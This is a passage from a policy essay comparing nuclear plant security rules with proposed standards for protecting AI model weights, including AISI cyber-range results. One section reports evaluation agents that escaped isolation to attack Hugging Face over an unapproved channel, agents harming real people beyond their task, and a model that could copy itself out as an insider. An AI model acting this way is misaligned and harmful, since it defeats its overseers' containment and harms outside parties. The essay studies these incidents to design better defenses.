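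In its outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organization has already implemented the moderate-impact baseline of SP 800-53, and asks readers whether another assumption would be better. The NRC started from the high-impact baseline for every reactor. The comparison is imperfect because the outline concerns organizations that use and fine-tune predictive AI, most of which have much less to lose than a reactor operator or a leading AI developer. If NIST made the same assumption for developers, though, a company would need more than the moderate baseline to defend against the attacker in the SL5 draft, which starts from the controls for classified systems.

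### What a company may do instead

A developer may depart from a measure listed in the European code, for example because it does not suit the developer's organization or computer systems, but must then "implement alternative security mitigations that achieve the respective mitigation objectives". The nuclear provision on alternative controls is similar, except that a reactor operator compares its alternative with the listed control or the threat behind it, while an AI developer uses the objective printed next to the measure.

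For example, the code lists email filtering as a way to reduce the risk of social engineering, in which an attacker tricks staff into letting them in. Suppose a developer instead bans email on every machine that can reach its weights. The ban is not a filter, but the developer can reasonably argue that it serves the same purpose, at least for those machines. Employees elsewhere in the company could still open a malicious attachment, so the developer would have to explain why that wouldn't help an attacker reach the weights.

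How demanding an objective is depends on its wording. Eight of the 25 objectives call for the "reduction" of a risk, without specifying by how much. Almost any sensible measure reduces the risk of social engineering a little. Seven others call for "prevention", for example of unauthorized copying of weights to devices that the company does not manage. Taken literally, that is very demanding, and even the listed measure (access management with alerts) might not achieve it. A regulator would presumably interpret both words sensibly, but the code gives no guidance on how.

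A weak substitute might pass this test and still leave the developer short of the Security Goal, which all the measures together have to meet. A reviewer who assesses them all against a named attacker should notice if several alternatives rely on the same safeguard, which the nuclear template's test can miss.

The SL5 draft leaves other choices to companies. Where it leaves one of NIST's blanks empty, the company chooses a value to suit its circumstances. The draft also includes an "applicable subset" of the government's standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The subset depends on whether a company is mainly worried about theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, stolen research and models that act on their own.

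The NIST overlays are voluntary, so a company can ignore any control and doesn't need a provision for alternatives. It might need one if a regulator or a large customer made the overlays compulsory, much as SP 800-53 controls became compulsory at reactors.

### Who checks the answer

The European code requires each developer to send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, before putting a model on the market. In the report, the developer must state the Security Goal, describe all its security measures and explain how they meet the goal. It must also say how far the measures match relevant guidance, and the code gives RAND's 2024 report as an example. The developer must justify any alternative it uses in place of a listed measure. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months.

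These provisions let a regulator see the whole argument, but not necessarily judge whether it is right. The code requires "regular independent external security reviews as appropriate" only if a developer's internal expertise is inadequate. The developer will usually be the first to judge whether its expertise is adequate. A company with a large security team could decide that it is, and few companies like to report that their expertise is inadequate.

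The European Commission's code is stricter about tests of what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon. Developers must use outside evaluators for these tests unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or they have searched properly and found no one qualified. The difference may reflect the danger of giving more outsiders access to the model's weights, although this reason does not appear in the code.

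The code does require some testing against simulated attackers. Developers must carry out frequent "red-teaming", in which a team plays the attacker, to check their network and physical access controls and find gaps. They must also run bug bounty programs, which pay members of the public to find flaws, and periodically test the integrity of their staff. This goes further than the NRC's cyber inspections, where a simulated attack is optional. However, the code leaves the frequency and difficulty open with the phrase "as appropriate", and the red team can consist of the developer's own employees. If an outside firm reviews the developer's security, the developer must include any available report in what it sends to the AI Office, subject to confidentiality.

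The AI Office can also ask questions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission could start enforcing the rules on these models on August 2, 2026, including by requesting information, demanding access to a model or having one recalled. A request for information about security doesn't test that security, but it gives the regulator a way to challenge a vague report.

To use these powers well, the regulator needs staff who understand the answers. When the code came out, the experts who had led the drafting recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people, recruiting faster and paying more. They cited the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had attracted specialists from the leading companies. They had an interest in seeing their own code enforced, but even 100 people would be a small staff for checking the safety and security of every leading AI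 company.

Outside verification is more awkward for the SL5 draft. The government system it borrows from requires official accreditation for a secure facility and government clearances for the people inside. Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building, and an internal clearance replaces the official one. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the best available private approximation of government clearances and list its adequacy as an open question. A company that follows the draft would therefore be certifying its own defenses against the world's most capable intelligence services.

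*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches three regimes with stronger checks that could make AI developers adopt common security requirements. It draws on interviews with experts and a study of seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health care.

| Proposed regime | Form of the requirements | Main outside checks |
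|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | A mixture of prescriptive and outcome-based, scaled to risk, with goals for protection against state attackers | Audits, inspections and government penetration tests |
| Authorization to sell to the federal government | Prescriptive, scaled to risk | Periodic audits by a third party |
| Certification by an industry body | Probably prescriptive, with some choice of method | Periodic audits by a third party |

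The government-enforced version would need a new law. A developer would register its model, assess itself and be placed in a risk tier. It would then submit a security plan, which the regulator would review and approve before inspecting the company. A reactor operator would recognize most of these steps. The main addition is a penetration test, in which government specialists would try to break in, so the regulator wouldn't rely only on paperwork. Companies would also have to report their risks every quarter.

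Mitch and colleagues expect this regime to provide the most security and to burden the industry most. They expect the industry-run scheme to have weaker requirements, because companies could decline to join if the standard were too strict. The authorization scheme would fall in between, since it would bind only developers that wanted federal customers. These ratings are judgments informed by other industries, not measurements of AI companies.

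They also describe a fourth option that would impose no requirements. Companies would regulate themselves, and the government would share threat intelligence and give developers more access to its penetration testing and personnel vetting programs. That access would help with the vetting problem in the SL5 draft, but only at companies that accepted it.

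## Which nuclear lessons apply to AI developers

Mitch and colleagues sketched regimes that draw partly on nuclear regulation. But AI developers differ from reactor operators in several ways, some of which change the form a security standard should take.

### Attackers who work for governments

In its June 2026 proposal to revise the reactor security rules, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the DBT focuses on "threats posed by non-state actors". An AI developer can't plan for those threats alone, since the draft SL5 standard assumes an attack by the most capable states. Even organizations with no weights to steal should apparently expect government attackers. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the annual report of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicts repeated AI-powered attacks on UK infrastructure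 within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states.

The NRC limits the DBT to attackers that private guards can handle. An AI regulator that copied this limit would leave out the attackers who cause the most concern about model weights, but one that dropped it might require security that no company can achieve yet. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated forum post, puts most AI companies at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. It also argues that companies will probably need government help, which would bring its own risks.

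A regulator could combine two kinds of requirement for AI developers. A performance requirement would make the developer stop the attackers it can realistically stop. For stronger attackers, a control list would make it take specified steps, such as starting work on secure buildings that take years to finish. A list makes sense there because nobody can yet promise to stop those attackers.

### A loss that nobody can repair

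A reactor operator mainly has to keep equipment working. If an attacker disables a pump and the staff restart it in time, the attack has failed, so the cyber rule sensibly requires a recovery plan. Recovery does little to help a developer whose weights are already on someone else's computer. A standard for weights should therefore give more credit to measures that prevent or slow copying, such as the SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data, than to measures that detect it afterwards.

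However, protections for secrets are easier to test than protections for equipment. Testers can't safely disable a reactor's cooling, but an AI developer could make a file of random numbers as large as its weights, store it under the same protections, and invite an outside team to copy it out. The team would be working inside the developer's real network, so some risk would remain, but much less than in a live attack on a safety system. Sabotage is harder to test safely, since a tester who corrupts a real training run may ruin it.

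### Slow rules, licenses and a unit of harm

Reactor equipment can stay in place for decades, and the rules for it change slowly. The NRC took 13 months to turn the executive order of May 2025 into a proposal, and operators would have 180 days to comply once it became final. An AI developer could easily replace its best model several times in that period. Any requirement that depends on current technology, such as a deadline for installing updates, therefore belongs in a document that the regulator can change quickly.

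The NRC can also refuse to license a plant if it doesn't believe the applicant's argument. This power matters most under an outcome rule, where the regulator must be able to ask for better evidence and withhold approval until it gets it. A regulator that cannot delay a model's release is in a weaker position, and may have to rely more on listed measures that a customer or outside auditor can also check.

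The power to refuse is of little use without people who can judge the evidence. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high attrition at the NRC and a White House proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". A new AI regulator would have to recruit such people from the start, competing with the companies it regulated.

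Nuclear regulators also have a unit of harm, the radiation dose. The NRC proposes to change the goal of physical security at existing plants from preventing significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage to preventing any release that exceeds set radiation doses. Using doses lets the agency compare very different reactors. For AI, there is no agreed unit for the harm a thief could do with a stolen model.

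The lack of a unit of harm is not much of a problem for a rule against theft, because a regulator can define theft without measuring the harm that follows. It does make it harder to decide which models need the most expensive protection. A regulator could sort models into a few broad tiers by what they can do, but developers would have good reason to dispute the boundaries.

### The closest nuclear parallel

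A leak of Safeguards Information, the NRC's category for sensitive security details, is probably the closest nuclear equivalent to the theft of model weights. The parallel is imperfect because a plant can at least change its defensive plans if they leak.

At present, anyone who holds this information must store it on standalone computers and may discuss it remotely only with technology that the NRC has approved. The June 2026 proposal would relax both rules. People could talk without asking the NRC first if they used commercial systems whose encryption complies with FIPS 140, a federal standard. They could also read documents on networked computers through a "thin client" or virtual desktop, which displays files stored on a central system. That system would need the controls in SP 800-171, which NIST wrote for sensitive but unclassified information.

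Elsewhere in the same proposal, the NRC would drop much more detail. It would no longer require plants to have at least ten armed responders, and it would replace a fixed lighting level with a duty to detect and assess intruders. But it would still name technical standards for protecting secrets.

A plausible reason for the difference is that an exercise can show that a plant has too few guards, but someone using a badly designed encryption product will probably notice nothing wrong. Specialists therefore need to examine the product once for all its users. The same is true of encryption for model weights, so an AI standard could reasonably name a technical standard for it even if it set outcomes for most other things.

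The proposal's wording is also useful because it refers to "an active, approved version" of FIPS 140, so the requirement would follow the standard as it changed. The list of controls in NEI 08-09, by contrast, still has its 2010 text. The thin client would also suit AI companies, whose staff can often work with a model through an interface without being able to copy its weights.

The comparison has limits, though. The NRC would keep named standards but loosen the protection, partly because the DBT focuses on non-state attackers. A foreign government might spend years trying to steal an AI developer's weights, so the same reasoning points toward stricter rules for AI developers. SP 800-171 is also a modest benchmark for protecting weights against such an attacker. And a company has to load its weights onto many chips to serve customers, whereas a document can sit on one server until somebody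 wants to read it.

The security proposal may also change. FedScoop reports that the NRC called a later rule on another subject "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" under the executive order, so the security proposal was evidently not final by then.

### How quickly the attacker improves

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. The next two models it reported on, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

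A doubling every 4.7 months makes the usual intervals between security checks look long:

| Interval | What happens at the end of it | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | A developer updates its report on its most capable models under the European code | 2.4 times |
| 24 months | A reactor operator analyzes whether its controls still work | 34 times |
| 36 months | The NRC inspects a plant's cyber security | About 200 times |

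AISI does not treat its curve as a forecast, and only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. It also limits how much text a model may process in each attempt. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length for them, so task length is not a promising candidate for the missing unit of harm.

AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network called Zero Energy, which it had expected to stay difficult for some time, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the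 two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run.

The Zero Energy network had many of the protections that a control list would require. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) mentions single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt there. An auditor with a checklist would have recorded the same controls before and after the newer models arrived, even though an attack that had always failed now always succeeded.

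The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody was defending the network, one set of Windows protections was off, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were disabled. A badly configured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or could evade a capable security team.

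Some evidence also comes from real attacks. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Victims getting better at recognizing AI's involvement could explain part of the increase.

These abilities also spread. AISI found that recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an ordinary criminal could soon have tools that only a few companies have now. A standard that named a "cybercrime syndicate" as the attacker would then refer to a quite different level of ability from one year to the next.

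Cheap attackers could at least make testing easier. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 59 attacks would cost about $10,000. If all 59 failed, the upper bound on the attacker's chance of success would fall below 5 percent. But failed attacks might run longer and cost more, and repeated attempts by one model are hardly independent. Fifty-nine failures would be fairly good evidence about that model on that network, but much weaker evidence about a foreign intelligence service with an employee inside the company.

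### When the attacker is the developer's own model

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the incident, reported that the agents had been exchanging messages and files through an unapproved channel.

Whether a control list would have exposed the weakness depends on the kind of weakness. An auditor might have noticed an open connection that the list required to be closed, but if the agents used a permitted service in an unexpected way, every item on the list could have been in order. In a comparable case, AISI built the Zero Energy network with help from a security company, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, but its router still had a configuration error that a model could exploit.

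A typical outcome test might not have helped either, because the testers would have been trying to get in. The most promising test would have put equally capable agents in the same environment and told them to get out. AISI did something similar on a small scale in April, when it placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment to see what it could learn. AISI reported that, despite its initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

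One drawback of an escape test is that it closely resembles the evaluation that went wrong. In August, AISI reported an incident of its own, in which agents took sustained action against real people beyond their assigned task. As AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains, it had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could not resume most evaluation work until around the start of October. A rule that relied entirely on such tests would have been hard to enforce during that time.

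AISI's remedies included tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring of its evaluations. Both could be added directly to a control list for the next organization that runs such evaluations.

The incidents also strongly support counting a developer's own models among the attackers it must be able to stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of leading AI companies, argues that a model in internal use could become an insider threat, for example by trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. The DBT already includes attackers with inside help, without implying that reactor staff are disloyal. But an AI standard should not copy the nuclear screening question that leaves out people with authorized access, because a model has authorized access by design. It runs on the machines that hold its weights.

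Including the model also has a practical advantage, because a developer can measure its own model's abilities but can only guess at a foreign government's. Before using a new model widely inside the company, the developer could run it against a copy of the company's defenses, with the model's safeguards against misuse switched off. The attacker named in the standard would then improve with each new model, without anyone having to amend the standard.

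A regulator would still need to hear about the failures. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a legally mandated system for incidents after deployment. Excluding earlier incidents could weaken security, since agents can attack a real company while their developer is still evaluating them.

### A design basis threat for AI developers

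RAND's security levels are probably the closest published equivalent of a DBT for AI developers. RAND wrote them partly to help companies update their threat models. To turn them into a DBT, a regulator would have to decide which level each kind of model needs, make that level binding, and revise the descriptions of attackers as their tools improve.

One objection is that most organizations have simpler problems, and a company that spends its time studying foreign intelligence services may neglect its passwords. According to ITPro, the NCSC found that 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways: attacks on public-facing software, deceptive messages, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote services. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh argues that the necessary tools and standards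 already exist and that organizations need to implement and check them more urgently.

This is a good reason to keep a basic list, but it does not show that the list is enough. The 88 percent figure covers only incidents that came to light, and a state that copied a company's weights would try to hide the theft.

The NRC's draft revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71 would cut about 19 percent of the controls, or roughly 28 percent if the count starts from 147, to focus on "safety and security over general cybersecurity hygiene". That may be sensible for isolated control equipment, but AI companies should be slower to copy it because their staff read email and install software on computers connected to the rest of the business.

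Another objection is secrecy. An AI regulator could describe the assumed attacker more openly than the NRC does, because the abilities of commercial models are already tested publicly, but it would presumably want to keep intelligence about particular governments secret. Companies would then need staff with security clearances to read the most important part.

Companies can also treat a named attacker as the most they have to defend against. Like a reactor operator, an AI company at SL3 might consider an attack by a foreign government someone else's responsibility, but the weights would still be stolen if the attack succeeded. Any standard with a limit, including a list, has this weakness, but naming the attacker at least lets the government see which threats remain and decide whether to deal with them itself.

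### One requirement, written three ways

Suppose a regulator wants to prevent the theft of a model whose weights take up two terabytes. It could write the requirement in any of these forms:

| Form | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| List | Encrypt the weights when storing or moving them. Keep a register of every device that holds them. Have two people approve each copy. Limit outgoing data from their network to one megabit per second. Install security updates within 14 days. |
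| Outcome | Prevent a cybercrime syndicate, a malicious employee or any model that the developer runs from copying the weights. Have an outside team test this every six months. |
| Outcome with an accepted list | Achieve the same outcome. The regulator presumes that a developer following its current list does so, unless a test or incident shows otherwise. A developer may replace a listed measure if it shows that its defenses as a whole still stop the named attackers. The list expires after 12 months unless the regulator renews it. |

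An auditor could check most of the list in a few days by comparing the register with the actual devices, reading the approval records and measuring the data rate. But the auditor would learn little about whether the measures were enough. Under the data limit, stealing the model would take about 185 days, which is long enough if the company needs 30 days to notice a slow leak. If the company then developed an equally capable model a tenth of the size, a thief could copy it in under 19 days, and the company would still comply with the list.

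The list has the same problem when attackers improve. Haigh now advises organizations to address vulnerabilities within hours, not days. A company that takes 14 days would still comply until the regulator changed the deadline.

Under the outcome version, the auditor would learn whether the testers copied the decoy file, how they did it and how long they took. If they succeeded, the company would clearly have something to fix. If they failed, the auditor would have to judge whether they were as capable as a real syndicate. Even if they were, one failed attempt would not be much evidence that a syndicate would fail too.

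The main advantage of this version is that it becomes stricter as attackers improve, because next year's syndicate will have better tools. But a company could fall out of compliance overnight because someone else released a powerful open-weight model, and it could fairly ask for notice and time to adjust. The regulator could instead specify exactly which tools the syndicate has, but it would then have to keep that description up to date, as it would a control list.

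With the combined version, an auditor could check the listed measures quickly and spend the remaining time on the alternatives and the test. Its clause on alternatives covers the defenses as a whole, unlike the one in NEI 08-09, so the developer should notice if three alternatives rely on the same administrator's account.

When attackers improve, the first sign may be that testers get past the defenses of a company that followed the whole list. The regulator would then know that the list was too weak for every company using it, and could revise it before the others failed their own tests. Because the list expires, the regulator has to review it even if nothing has gone wrong. But a slow regulator could leave companies without an accepted list, so it might need to allow a short grace period.

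Most companies would probably follow the list, as every operating American reactor has. That is fine as long as somebody keeps running the tests. If testing lapsed, or if companies could choose lenient testers, the presumption would almost never be overturned, and the combined version would work much like the first version.
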